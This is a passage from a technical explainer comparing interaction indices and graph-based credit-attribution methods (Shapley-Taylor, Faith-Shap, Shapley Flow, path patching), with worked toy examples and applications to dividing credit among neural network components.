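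The *Banzhaf interaction index* uses a simpler average, in which every coalition of the other players counts equally. This amounts to switching each of them on by a coin flip. A dividend of $T$ contributes to the joint effect of $S$ only if the other members of $T$ are all on, so

$$I_{\text{B}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T| - |S|}}$$

With three players, the pair scores are the same as before. The single scores, known as Banzhaf values, are 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 in the backup game. They add up to 5/4, so efficiency fails even without the pairs. The Banzhaf value instead satisfies *2-efficiency*, which means that when two players are merged, the merged player gets the sum of their scores. If we merge $a$ and $b$, the merged player and $c$ play an AND game, and the merged player gets 1/2, which is 1/4 + 1/4. Under the Shapley value it also gets 1/2, but $a$ and $b$ had only 1/6 each.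 So an analyst can raise two heads' combined Shapley credit by treating them as one component, without changing the network. Grabisch and Roubens also derive the Banzhaf index from the recursive axiom, with 2-efficiency in place of efficiency for the single scores.

### Accounting for the whole effect

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal drop the recursive axiom and bring efficiency back. To fix $p$ and $q$ they add an *interaction distribution* axiom, which forbids giving any of a group's pure joint effect to a smaller group, unless the smaller group has the maximum size in the report. At order two, none of a trio's dividend may go to single players. That makes $q = 0$ and $p = 1/3$. For a report of order $k$, the *Shapley-Taylor index* is

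$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}} & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

The random-order procedure still works. The Shapley value gives a group's dividend to the last member to arrive, while Shapley-Taylor at order two gives the dividend of any group with at least two members to the last two to arrive. Each pair in the group is equally likely to be those two. In the backup game, $ab$ gets −1/3, $ac$ and $bc$ get 2/3 each, and the single players get 0, for a total of 1.

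The name refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function near a starting point using its derivatives there, plus a remainder term. Here the starting point is the empty model, the smaller groups get the derivatives, and the groups of maximum size get the remainder. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for these largest groups therefore mix effects from groups of different sizes. Raising the order reduces the mixing but adds more scores to report. The single scores at order two have the opposite problem, since they reflect only what each player does alone. Path $c$ scores 0 even though the behavior fails without it, so a reader has to look at the pair scores to see that $c$ matters.

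Another way to restore the total is to keep the Shapley interaction index for the largest groups and adjust the scores of the smaller ones. Researchers call the result *n-SII* or *k-SII*. At order two, it leaves the pair scores alone and takes half of each from the Shapley value of each member:

$$I_{n\text{-SII}}(i) = \phi_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{j \neq i} I_{\text{Sh}}(ij) = m(i) - \sum_{\substack{T \ni i \\ |T| \geq 3}} \frac{|T| - 2}{2|T|}\, m(T)$$

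In the backup game, the correction subtracts half the sum of each path's pair scores from its individual score. Path $a$ stays at 1/6 because its pair scores, −1/2 and 1/2, cancel. Path $c$ drops from 2/3 to 1/6 because its pair scores are both 1/2. All three paths now score 1/6, and adding the pair scores brings the total to 1. (At higher orders the correction uses Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6.) However, the corrected index, n-SII, violates the recursive axiom. At order two, $a$ scores 1 when $c$ is always on and 0 when $c$ is always off, so the axiom requires $ac$ to score 1, but it scores 1/2.

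### Fitting every coalition at once

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar start from a property of the Shapley value that has nothing to do with fairness. Suppose we try to predict the value of every coalition by adding up scores for its members. Require the prediction to be exact for the empty and full coalitions, and minimize the squared errors on the others with weights proportional to

$$\frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n - |S|)}$$

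The best scores are then the Shapley values. *Faith-Shap* keeps the weights but also lets the prediction use pairs or larger groups. Tsai and colleagues prove that it is the only index that comes from a best fit of this kind and satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. The best-fit requirement replaces the recursive and interaction distribution axioms, which they consider less natural.

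In the backup game, single and pair scores cannot reproduce the trio's dividend, so some predictions must be wrong. With three players, the six coalitions between empty and full have equal weight, and spreading the error evenly across them minimizes the total squared error. Each single player's predicted value is then 1/6 too high and each pair's is 1/6 too low. The single scores are therefore 1/6. The prediction for $ac$ is 5/6, which requires a pair score of 1/2, and the prediction for $ab$ is −1/6, which requires −1/2. The squared errors add up to 1/6. Shapley-Taylor, used as a predictor, is exact for single players but off by 1/3 for every pair, so its total squared error is 1/3.

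The general formula for order $k$ is

$$I_{\text{FS}}(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k - |S|} \frac{|S|}{k + |S|} \binom{k}{|S|} \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ |T| > k}} \frac{\binom{|T| - 1}{k}}{\binom{|T| + k - 1}{k + |S|}}\, m(T)$$

At order two, Faith-Shap and n-SII both give each pair in a trio half of the trio's dividend and each player minus one sixth of it, so the two indices agree in any game of three players. They can differ in games of four. A four-player dividend of 1 gives each pair 1/3 and each player −1/4 under n-SII, but 3/10 and −1/5 under Faith-Shap.

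(If every coalition has equal weight and the prediction need not be exact anywhere, the result is Faith-Banzhaf, which satisfies 2-efficiency but not efficiency. Its scores for the largest groups are the Banzhaf interaction scores, and *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) points out that one can define the Banzhaf interaction index through this approximation problem instead of axioms.)

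Tsai and colleagues illustrate the advantage of fitting with a job for 11 people, none of whom can do anything alone. In groups of two or more, each person contributes 1 unit, but each pair loses 0.1 on average because the two may fail to cooperate. A reasonable summary would be about 1 per person and −0.1 per pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091, while Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and +0.1. If the loss per pair is 0.2, all 11 people together earn 0, and Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and pair, even though any group of 2 to 10 people earns a positive amount.

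The second case is a serious problem for Shapley-Taylor, but the first is less clear. Two people earn 1.9 together and nothing apart, so a positive pair score isn't absurd, and Faith-Shap's 0.95 is badly wrong as a prediction of what one person earns alone. The example also suits Faith-Shap because, apart from the rule that a person working alone earns nothing, the payoff is already a sum of single and pair terms, which is the form Faith-Shap fits.

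### The same pair in different contexts

| Index at order two | ab | ac and bc, each | a and b, each | c | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 7/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| n-SII | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

Tsai and colleagues, drawing partly on earlier work, show that each index averages a pair's expected joint effect when each player outside the pair is on with probability $x$. The pair scores differ because the indices weight the values of $x$ differently. In the backup game, the expected joint effect is $-x$ for $ab$ and $1 - x$ for $ac$ and $bc$. The Banzhaf index uses only $x = 1/2$, while the Shapley interaction index weights all values from 0 to 1 equally. Shapley-Taylor at order two weights them by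 $2(1 - x)$, which emphasizes models with few players on and gives an average $x$ of 1/3. Faith-Shap weights them by $6x(1 - x)$, which emphasizes models with about half the players on and gives an average $x$ of 1/2.

Fujimoto and colleagues also discuss the *chaining interaction index*, another extension of the Shapley value, which weights pairs by $2x$. It gives more weight to nearly full models and yields −2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 in the backup game. Putting all the weight at $x = 0$ gives the dividends, and putting it all at $x = 1$ gives the co-Möbius transform, which measures the joint effect with everyone else present. A pair score therefore always depends on which state of the rest of the model is treated as typical. For someone who plans to remove two heads from an otherwise intact network, the relevant values of $x$ are near 1, where Shapley-Taylor puts the least weight.

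In the backup game, all five indices classify $a$ and $b$ as redundant and each as synergistic with $c$. The signs can differ in other games. For the 11 people with a loss of 0.1 per pair, the pair score is positive under Shapley-Taylor, negative under Faith-Shap and exactly 0 under the Shapley interaction index. An average joint effect is the natural choice for learning whether two players usually help or hinder each other. Accounting for the whole effect, as in an audit, requires an efficient index, and a fit suits experiments that aim to predict ablations nobody has run.

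### The three-way XOR

If a function's only interaction is among three players, a report limited to pairs contains no genuine interaction. The simplest example is three-way XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If a fair coin flip replaces each missing input, the average output is 1/2 whenever at least one input is missing, whatever the others are. Every coalition except the full one therefore has value 1/2. The empty coalition has a dividend of 1/2, single players and pairs have 0, and the trio has +1/2 if the output is 1 or −1/2 if it is 0.

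A theorem about this function, published by Aghilar and colleagues in June 2026, divides signed pair scores into two kinds. "Faithful" indices, such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, give every pair 0, which erases the joint effect. "Projective" indices, such as the Shapley interaction index and n-SII at order two, give every pair 1/4, which makes a three-way effect look like three pairwise ones.

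The part about the projective indices is correct, but the part about Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap holds only if the report goes up to order three. The proof assumes that their pair scores never depend on dividends of larger groups, but the formulas above show that they do when pairs are the largest groups in the report. At order two, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a third of the trio's 1/2, which is 1/6, while Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/4 and each player −1/12. At order three, both give each pair 0 and the trio its full 1/2, so the effect still appears in the report.

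The paper's experiments fit the corrected version better. For networks trained on XOR, the paper reports how large its alternative measurements are relative to each index's pair scores. The ratio is 411.88 for kADD-SHAP, which the theorem classes as projective, and the same for Faith-Shap. The ratios would be unlikely to match if one index gave pair scores near 0 and the other gave 1/4. They are also surprisingly large, since the exact values for a single input give a ratio of 2. Scores of +1/4 and −1/4 may have canceled in an average over inputs, which would inflate the ratio without telling us much about the indices.

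Any report that stops at pairs must still either leave out a three-way effect or spread it over smaller groups, and once it is spread, readers can't tell it from a real pairwise effect. For example, a game with three real pair dividends of 1/6 would have the same order-two Shapley-Taylor report as the XOR, but knowing two inputs would already change the output in that game, unlike in the XOR. Aghilar and colleagues describe the theorem as an exact failure on a minimal example, not a universal impossibility.

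### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Their alternative is the profile, already applied to the AND and OR games, that compares a player's smallest, solo and largest contributions. They measure a contribution by the drop in prediction error, instead of the change in output, when player $i$ joins a coalition $C$. If we call this gain $g_i(C)$, the unique, redundant and synergistic parts are

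$$U_i = \min_C g_i(C), \qquad R_i = g_i(\varnothing) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C g_i(C) - g_i(\varnothing)$$

The unique part is negative if the player does harm in its least favorable context. The three parts always add up to the player's largest gain.

In the XOR, an input reduces the expected squared error only if the other two are already known, in which case the error falls from 1/2 to 0. Its profile is therefore (0, 0, 1/2), which correctly shows pure synergy. The profile does not show how many partners the synergy requires, because an input to a two-way AND game with a payoff of 1/2 has the same profile.

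The profile has a worse gap in the backup game, if we use the game's values as the gains. Path $a$ adds nothing alone and 1 when only $c$ is on, so its profile is (0, 0, 1). Path $b$ has the same profile, and so does $c$, which adds nothing alone and 1 when either of the others is on. The profile therefore can't distinguish the two replaceable paths from the indispensable one, although the Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 do. It shows no redundancy because redundancy is measured as a drop from what a path adds alone, and in this game no path adds anything alone.

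A version for pairs defines synergy as the largest positive joint effect in any context, and redundancy as the size of the largest negative one. In the backup game, $ab$ has a redundancy of 1 and no synergy, while $ac$ and $bc$ have a synergy of 1 and no redundancy. This is correct, but the signed pair scores gave the same answer. The pair version is most useful when two players help each other in some contexts and replace each other in others, because a signed average can then be near 0 even though synergy and redundancy are both large. It still has the XOR problem, since it gives each of the three pairs a synergy of 1/2.

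### Should redundancy lower a player's credit?

Another complaint concerns the Shapley value itself. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, rewrite it as what the player does alone plus a weighted sum of its joint effects with every other player in every context:

$$\phi_i = v(i) - v(\varnothing) + \sum_{t=0}^{n-2} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{t}} \sum_{j \neq i} \;\sum_{\substack{T \subseteq N \setminus ij \\ |T| = t}} \Delta_{ij}(T)$$

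Path $a$ in the backup game gains 1/3 from its synergy with $c$ and loses 1/6 to its redundancy with $b$. The paper argues that such deductions are a mistake. If no joint effect is negative, the game is *convex*, and every player has reason to join the full coalition. But a neural network uses all its inputs even when they interfere with each other, and components such as max pooling and softmax attention make negative joint effects common. Splitting a fixed total then gives low scores to players that could have contributed a great deal.

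The main example adds up two maximums,

$$\max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + \max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8)$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the player is on and 0 otherwise. Player 8 can produce 7 and player 4 only 4, but their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25. The paper's proposed rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions, replaces every negative joint effect in the formula with 0. Player 8 then gets 7 and player 4 gets 4. In convex games the rule agrees with the Shapley value.

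But the Shapley ranking is sensible if we want to know what these players do in the model as it stands. With all eight players on, the output is 11. Removing player 4 lowers it to 8, while removing player 8 lowers it only to 10, because three others can still supply 6. The new rule measures what each player could contribute, and these potential contributions overlap, so the eight scores in this example add up to 32 rather than 11.

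The rule gives up linearity as well as efficiency, because it sets negative numbers to 0. The scores for an average over several prompts are therefore generally not the average of the scores for each prompt. The scores also depend on whether we add paths or remove them. When we count losses from the full model, every joint effect changes sign, so redundancy becomes synergy and the rule discards the joint effects it kept before. In the backup game, path $c$ gets 2/3 if we add paths and 1 if we remove them, while its Shapley value is 2/3 in both cases.

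Chang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding negative effects can misrepresent some variables when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression. There is a good case for keeping the Shapley value to divide credit and reporting pair scores next to it, so that readers can see when redundancy explains a low value. The positive-only rule is better suited to finding components that could take over a behavior.

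*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The first five rules in the table satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

| Rule | What singles it out | What it gives up | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | Recursive axiom, with Shapley values for single players | Efficiency once pairs are included | Finding whether players help or replace each other across contexts |
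| Banzhaf interaction | Recursive axiom and 2-efficiency | Efficiency, even for single players | The same, when the grouping of components may change |
| Shapley-Taylor | Efficiency and interaction distribution | Recursive axiom; single scores ignore all company | Accounting for the total while keeping solo effects separate |
| Faith-Shap | Efficiency and best weighted fit | Recursive and interaction distribution axioms | Predicting the effects of untested ablations |
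| n-SII | Shapley interaction scores for the largest groups, corrected to be efficient | Recursive axiom | Accounting for the total with averaged pair effects |
| Aggregated Positive Interactions | Shapley formula without negative joint effects | Efficiency and linearity | Finding players that could produce the behavior |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic profile | Smallest, solo and largest gain | Efficiency and linearity | Showing how much a player's effect varies with context |

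## Dividing credit among edges and paths of a graph

The rules so far assume that we can switch on any set of players. Heads and input words allow this, but paths share components and connections, so switching off one path usually switches off others. In the four-path network, $y = x + A(x) + B(x + A(x))$, removing $A$ switches off both the path through $A$ alone and the path through $A$ and then $B$. We can test only 4 of the 16 coalitions of paths by removing components.

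Cutting connections is more precise. This network has six connections, and cutting the right ones can produce any of the 16 coalitions. But with one more component, some coalitions become impossible to produce. Suppose $C$ comes after $B$, and every component reads from all the earlier ones. We want to keep only the paths input → B → C → output and input → A → B → output. Their connections also form the paths input → B → output and input → A → B → C → output, so we can't cut these two without cutting a path we want to keep. The Shapley value of a path depends on the value of every coalition, including those that no removal can produce.

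### One copy of the input for every path

Path patching avoids this problem by copying parts of the graph. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define an operation called Treeify, which copies any part whose output goes to more than one place, along with everything that feeds it, until each recipient has its own copy. In the four-path network, $A$ feeds both the output and $B$, so Treeify produces two copies of $A$ and the same four copies of the input as before. The order of copying doesn't affect the resulting tree, and if every copy of the input holds the same prompt, the tree computes the same output as the network. To test a coalition, we give its paths the original prompt and all other paths an altered one.

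For GPT-2 small, the full tree would have about $10^{17}$ copies of the input, but building it is unnecessary because a branch whose copies are all the same prompt gives the same output as an ordinary run on that prompt.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test an explanation of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, such as by helping to predict "athan" after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N". The explanation, for a two-layer transformer without MLPs, says only a few paths matter to each of the heads' three inputs (value, query and key). On the paper's scale, 100% means the same loss as the original model on every token, and 0% means doing as badly as when every path through the induction heads carries activations from another text. Restricting only the value, query or key to its few paths gave scores of 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%, respectively. Restricting all three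 gave 28.2%. The separate shortfalls from 100% add up to about 134 points, but the joint shortfall is only about 72. Interactions could explain the gap, but so could effects of opposite sign, because the scale uses absolute differences in loss.

### Path-specific effects

Researchers in causal inference studied this kind of measurement before anyone applied it to transformers. In *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, Shpitser (2012) gives the example of genetic variants that increase both smoking and the risk of lung cancer. The variants might cause cancer directly or by making people smoke more. If all the relationships are linear, the effect along each path is the product of the coefficients on it, and these effects add up to the total effect.

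For other relationships, Judea Pearl defined the *path-specific effect* in 2001. It is the change in the outcome when we change the cause along one chosen path and keep its old value along all the others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that path patching computes a deterministic version of this quantity. In the four-path network, the path-specific effects of raising $x$ from 0 to 1 are the effects of adding each path alone. The effects of lowering $x$ from 1 to 0 are the losses from removing each path from the full model.

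Neither set adds up to the total of 12. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) gives a more extreme case. Let $X_2 = X_1$ and $Y = X_1X_2$, and raise $X_1$ from 0 to 1. $Y$ rises by 1, but the path-specific effects of the direct path and of the path through $X_2$ are both 0. Pearl found it "strange" that such effects need not add up. Each effect here correctly describes what one path does while the other stays at its old value, but together they leave the whole increase in $Y$ unassigned.

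### Shapley Flow

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) divides the whole effect among the edges of a graph. The method was designed for models whose inputs affect one another, as age affects blood pressure. But it needs only a graph without cycles and a function at each node, both of which a neural network's computation has.

Every node starts at its value on a baseline input. When an edge fires, it sends the current value of its source to the node at its far end, which recomputes its output using the last value received along each incoming edge. An edge can fire more than once with different values, so the order of firing matters. The method therefore replaces sets of players with *histories*, which are lists of the edges that have fired so far.

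The method uses only depth-first histories. Pick an order for the edges leaving each node, follow one edge from the input, and continue all the way to the output before going back for the next edge. Every time the output changes, credit the change to the path just followed. Here is one such history for the four-path network, with $x$ going from 0 to 1:

| Edges that fire | Change inside the network | Output | Credit |
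|---|---|---|---|
| Input → B → output | B goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 to the path through B |
| Input → A → output | A goes from 0 to 2 | 3 | 2 to the path through A |
| A → B → output | B goes from 1 to 9 | 11 | 8 to the path through A, then B |
| Input → output | None | 12 | 1 to the direct path |

The edge from $B$ to the output fires twice. A path's score is its average credit over all depth-first orderings, and an edge's score is the sum over the paths that contain it:

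$$\tilde\phi(p) = \frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi}\big[\nu(\text{paths up to and including } p) - \nu(\text{paths before } p)\big], \qquad \phi(e) = \sum_{p \ni e}\tilde\phi(p)$$

$\Pi$ is the set of depth-first orderings, and $\nu$ is the output after the listed paths have fired in the order $\pi$. The path through $B$ alone comes before the path through $A$ and then $B$ in half the orderings, so the path scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the same as the Shapley values. The edge into $A$ gets 8, the sum of the 2 on the edge from $A$ to the output and the 6 on the edge from $A$ to $B$. The edges into $B$ get 3 and 6, and the edge out of $B$ gets 9.

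Wang and colleagues use the OR game to show why averaging over histories is needed. In this game, leave-one-out effects give both inputs 0. In each history, the edge that fires first raises the output to 1, and each edge fires first in half of the histories, so each gets 1/2.

The axioms refer to cuts, which divide the graph into a part containing the input and a part containing the output:

- Efficiency: the edges crossing any cut have scores that add up to the whole change in output.
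- Linearity: the same condition as for the Shapley value.
- Dummy: an edge that never changes the output gets 0.
- Boundary consistency: an edge that crosses two different cuts gets the same score from both.

Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. The proof resembles Shapley's, but its simple games have a payoff of 1 only if the history begins with a particular list of edges. Only the final edge on that list changes the payoff, so the dummy axiom gives that edge all the credit, and the efficiency axiom fixes the amount. Linearity extends the result to every other game. Equal treatment follows from the general form of the efficiency axiom, which gives every allowed history the same weight, so no symmetry axiom is included.

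Boundary consistency is the reason for the depth-first rule. Suppose a signal can reach an OR gate through $A$ or $B$, so each branch gets 1/2. We then find that $A$ passes the signal on through $C$ and $D$, either of which is enough. The ordinary Shapley value gives each of the three interchangeable paths 1/3, which raises $A$'s branch to 2/3 although the network has not changed. Depth-first orderings finish one branch before starting another, so the paths through $C$ and $D$ get 1/4 each and $B$ keeps its 1/2.

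### Earlier methods as cuts

Wang and colleagues adapt an example from Pearl in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, and both make the pavement wet. A model predicts whether the pavement is slippery, directly using only the sprinkler and the wetness. SHAP, the usual way of applying Shapley values to inputs, varies each input independently and gives the season no credit, although changing the season would change the prediction. Asymmetric Shapley values (ASV) average only over orders in which causes come before effects. They give the season all the credit and the sprinkler none, although switching off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal Shapley values divide the credit between the season and the variables it affects, so the season gets less credit merely because the graph includes its effects.

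In Shapley Flow, the credits on the edges leaving the season add up to the whole effect, and so do the credits on the edges entering the model. SHAP reports the credits on the edges entering the model, while ASV reports those on the edges leaving the sources. Shapley Flow reduces to SHAP if every input has a single edge to the model, and it matches ASV at the source nodes if the graph includes all the dependencies among the inputs. If the graph is a tree, the edges into its leaves get the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for players in predefined groups.

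The choice of method can change whether an input appears to raise or lower a prediction. Using health data from 9,932 people, Wang and colleagues explained one person's predicted risk of death. Age scored 0.1 under SHAP and 0.16 under ASV, but −0.26 under a version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs from their correlations with known ones, which made being older look protective for this person. Given the person's magnesium level, the expected age was higher than the true age, so revealing the true age lowered the predicted risk. The result also shows how much Shapley Flow depends on its graph, and Wang and colleagues call the graph they used an oversimplification.

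They also report that only Shapley Flow recovered both direct and indirect effects without error in linear models. This is a weak test of how Shapley Flow divides joint effects, because linear models have none. In a linear model, one ordering is enough to get the exact scores. Methods that score a transformer's paths from a single run get the same simplification by freezing the transformer's nonlinear parts.

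### Upstream or downstream?

Three other methods give different answers when one node passes on what it received from another. *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) introduced *recursive Shapley values*, which work from the top down. They first divide the effect among the sources, with every later edge active. A separate game at each node then divides that node's credit among its outgoing edges. In this game, the value of a set of edges is the credit the node would have received if only those outgoing edges were active. Singal et al. prove that this is the only rule in their framework that satisfies linearity, symmetry between equivalent outgoing edges, zero credit for redundant edges, and conservation of flow. In their $Y = X_1X_2$ example, each path gets 1/2.

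*Intrinsic causal contribution* credits a node only for what it adds itself. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) compares this to three authors who each add a section to a document in turn. The third author hands over all three sections but wrote only one. The method rewrites the outcome as a function of the independent outside influence on each node, then calculates the Shapley values of those influences. The paper applies it to uncertainty, measured by variance or entropy, but the same calculation works for a change in value.

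*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DAG-SHAP, a method that fixes the value sent along one edge at a time. It averages over all orders in which the edges into a node come before the edges out of it. A node's score is the sum of its outgoing edges' scores.

A graph from Sun and colleagues allows a direct comparison of the methods. Let $X_1 = n_1$, $X_2 = X_1 + n_2$ and $Y = \max(X_1, X_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are outside influences. Raising both influences from 0 to 1 raises $X_1$ from 0 to 1, and $X_2$ and $Y$ from 0 to 2. For Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values, the graph includes $n_1$ and $n_2$ as sources.

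| Method | X₁ → X₂ | X₁ → Y | X₂ → Y | Credit to X₁ | Credit to X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting whole nodes (causal Shapley values) | – | – | – | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Shapley Flow | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7/4 | 1 | 7/4 |
| Recursive Shapley | 3/4 | 1/4 | 7/4 | 1 | 7/4 |
| Intrinsic contribution | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Edge intervention | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $X_2$ directly to 2 gives it credit for the unit it inherited from $X_1$. Shapley Flow credits both nodes with the 3/4 that passes through them, so their scores add up to 11/4, although only 2 units cross any single cut. Sun and colleagues object to this double counting, and also argue that Shapley Flow cannot isolate what $X_2$ adds by itself. Adding the node scores does count the 3/4 twice, but the second objection applies only if the graph leaves out $n_2$. Wang and colleagues attach a noise source to every variable to isolate what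 that variable adds, and here the edge from $n_2$ to $X_2$ gets a credit of 1.

Sun and colleagues report 3/2 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$, and take this as a sign that their method correctly ranks $X_1$ higher. But their calculation starts from an output of 0 and then averages over outside influences drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average output before any intervention is 1 under that distribution. Starting from 1 gives each variable 1/2, so $X_1$ no longer ranks higher.

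Intrinsic contribution and edge intervention are poorly suited to dividing credit inside a neural network. A head or an MLP adds no outside influence to its inputs, so its intrinsic contribution is 0, as Janzing and colleagues find for a node that copies its parent. Edge intervention also gives 0 to every edge that leaves an internal component. By the time the method fixes such an edge, all the component's inputs already have their final values, so fixing the edge changes nothing. Both methods give all the credit to the model's input, which sensibly identifies the source of the information but doesn't help find the components that process it. Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values do give credit to internal edges.

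### Scoring flows in graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In each layer, every node receives messages from its neighbors. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) scores *message flows*, which are complete routes through the network with one edge per layer. The paper gives the example of a traffic jam at an intersection. Scores for single roads can show which roads feed the jam and which lead away from it, but they can't show whether the cars from one road continue to the left or to the right, which a planner needs to know to design an overpass.

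Flows share edges, as paths do. FlowX puts the edges of all layers in a random order and removes them one at a time, without copying anything. Each removal cuts off some flows, and FlowX divides the resulting change in the prediction equally among them. Each flow therefore gets one score per random order, and FlowX usually uses 50 orders.

The equal division violates the dummy axiom. Suppose edge $e$ in the first layer leads to edges $g$ and $h$ in the second, and a prediction worth 1 depends only on the flow through $e$ and $g$. In a third of the orders, $e$ is removed first, both flows disappear together, and each gets 1/2. The flow through $e$ and $h$ therefore averages 1/6 although it does not affect the prediction. Symmetry also fails, because two flows with the same effects can share their edges with different numbers of other flows. A plain average over removal orders would satisfy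 linearity and efficiency, since the changes within each order add up to the total. But FlowX averages separately for each position in the order and then sums the results, so its scores generally add up to a different total.

FlowX then trains the scores by replacing the fixed weights of the Shapley formula with one learned weight for each position in the removal order. One version is trained to find edges whose removal changes the prediction, and another to find edges that preserve the prediction by themselves. Learned weights don't have to preserve any total, and they depend nonlinearly on the prediction, so the scores also lose linearity. None of the four Shapley axioms holds in general after training. Two weaker properties still hold because all flows in a graph share the same weights. A flow with only zeros in its record still scores 0, and flows with identical records get identical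 scores. Gui and colleagues report better results than ten other methods at finding necessary and sufficient edges. This is good evidence for using the scores to find such edges, which is also what the training optimizes, but the scores are still not shares of the prediction.

In *FSX*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticize FlowX for the amount of computation it needs and for treating flows in isolation from the structure of the input graph. Their method weakens individual messages to see which ones matter, keeps the part of the graph that carries the important ones, and makes its nodes the players. This avoids the problem of removing flows, but it doesn't score each flow separately.

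### Questions the theorems leave open

Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values each have a uniqueness theorem, and they agree on the small graph above, but they can disagree on other graphs. Suppose $J$ adds two inputs and sends the sum to $K$ and $L$. $K$ squares the sum, $L$ passes it on unchanged, and the output is the product of the two results. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, $J$ goes from 0 to 2 and the output goes from 0 to 8. Recursive Shapley gives 4 each to the edges from $J$ to $K$ and from $J$ to $L$, because neither edge changes the output while the other is inactive. Shapley Flow gives them 5 and 3, respectively. In its histories, $J$ rises to 1 and then to 2, and on the second step the edge to $K$ can raise the output even before the edge to $L$ fires again.

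If a single input takes $J$ from 0 to 2 in one step, Shapley Flow also gives 4 and 4. So drawing one source as two can change the scores of edges further down, even though boundary consistency keeps upstream scores the same when we add detail downstream. Intrinsic contribution also depends on how we draw the graph. If we leave out a node's source, the node gets credit for everything it inherited from that source. For a transformer, we have to decide whether to treat a layer, a head or each of a head's three inputs as a node, and the axioms don't determine this choice.

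The division of credit also depends on which orderings are allowed, and that choice is just as open. In the comparison above, the edges from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and from $X_1$ to $Y$ each raise the output to 1 if fixed alone, but edge intervention gives them 2/3 and 1/3. The edge to $X_2$ gets more only because it must also precede the edge from $X_2$ to $Y$, which puts it before the edge from $X_1$ to $Y$ in two of the three allowed orders.

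We also can't tell from edge scores whether two paths interact where they meet. If we replace $B$ in the four-path network, which squares its input, with a component that triples its input, the output is still 12, the paths still score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and every edge keeps its score. But removing the path that scores 3 now lowers the output by 3 instead of 5. To tell the two networks apart, we need the dividend of the pair of paths that meet in $B$, which is 4 with squaring and 0 with tripling.

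## Path scores read from a single run of the model

Language model researchers often make a nonlinear model linear, much as replacing $B$ with the tripling component did for the four-path network. They run the model once, record the values of its nonlinear parts and hold those values fixed. Everything else is linear, so each path makes its own contribution and the contributions add up to the output. Researchers therefore don't need to test any coalitions.

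In that network, $B$ receives 3 and multiplies it by itself, so holding one of the two 3s fixed gives the tripling version. The path scores equal the Shapley values, and they include the pair's joint effect without showing it separately.

The match with the Shapley values depends on $B$ squaring its input. If $B$ instead cubed its input and we froze the square of that input at 9, the two paths would get scores of 9 and 18, while their Shapley values would be 10 and 17.

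### What freezing does to a product

Many of a transformer's nonlinear steps multiply two quantities. An attention head multiplies the value at each position by an attention weight, normalization multiplies the residual stream by a scaling factor, and the MLPs of many recent models multiply a signal by a gate. If one path sets a gate to 2 and another delivers a signal of 5, the output is 10.

| Method | Path that sets the gate | Path that delivers the signal | Sum |
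|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate at 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Freeze nothing and multiply each input by its slope | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| The same, with both scores halved | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Remove each path separately | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value with a baseline of 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Freezing the gate preserves the total but gives the whole joint effect to the signal. Researchers usually treat attention this way, so the paths that determine where a head attends get no credit. For gated MLPs, *RelP* (2025) halves the scores instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that the scores then add up to the output if attention and normalization are frozen. It also shows that without the halving, every gated MLP along a path would double the path's score. The activation function inside the gate needs freezing too. For the common function $u \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(u)$,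 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* holds the sigmoid constant.

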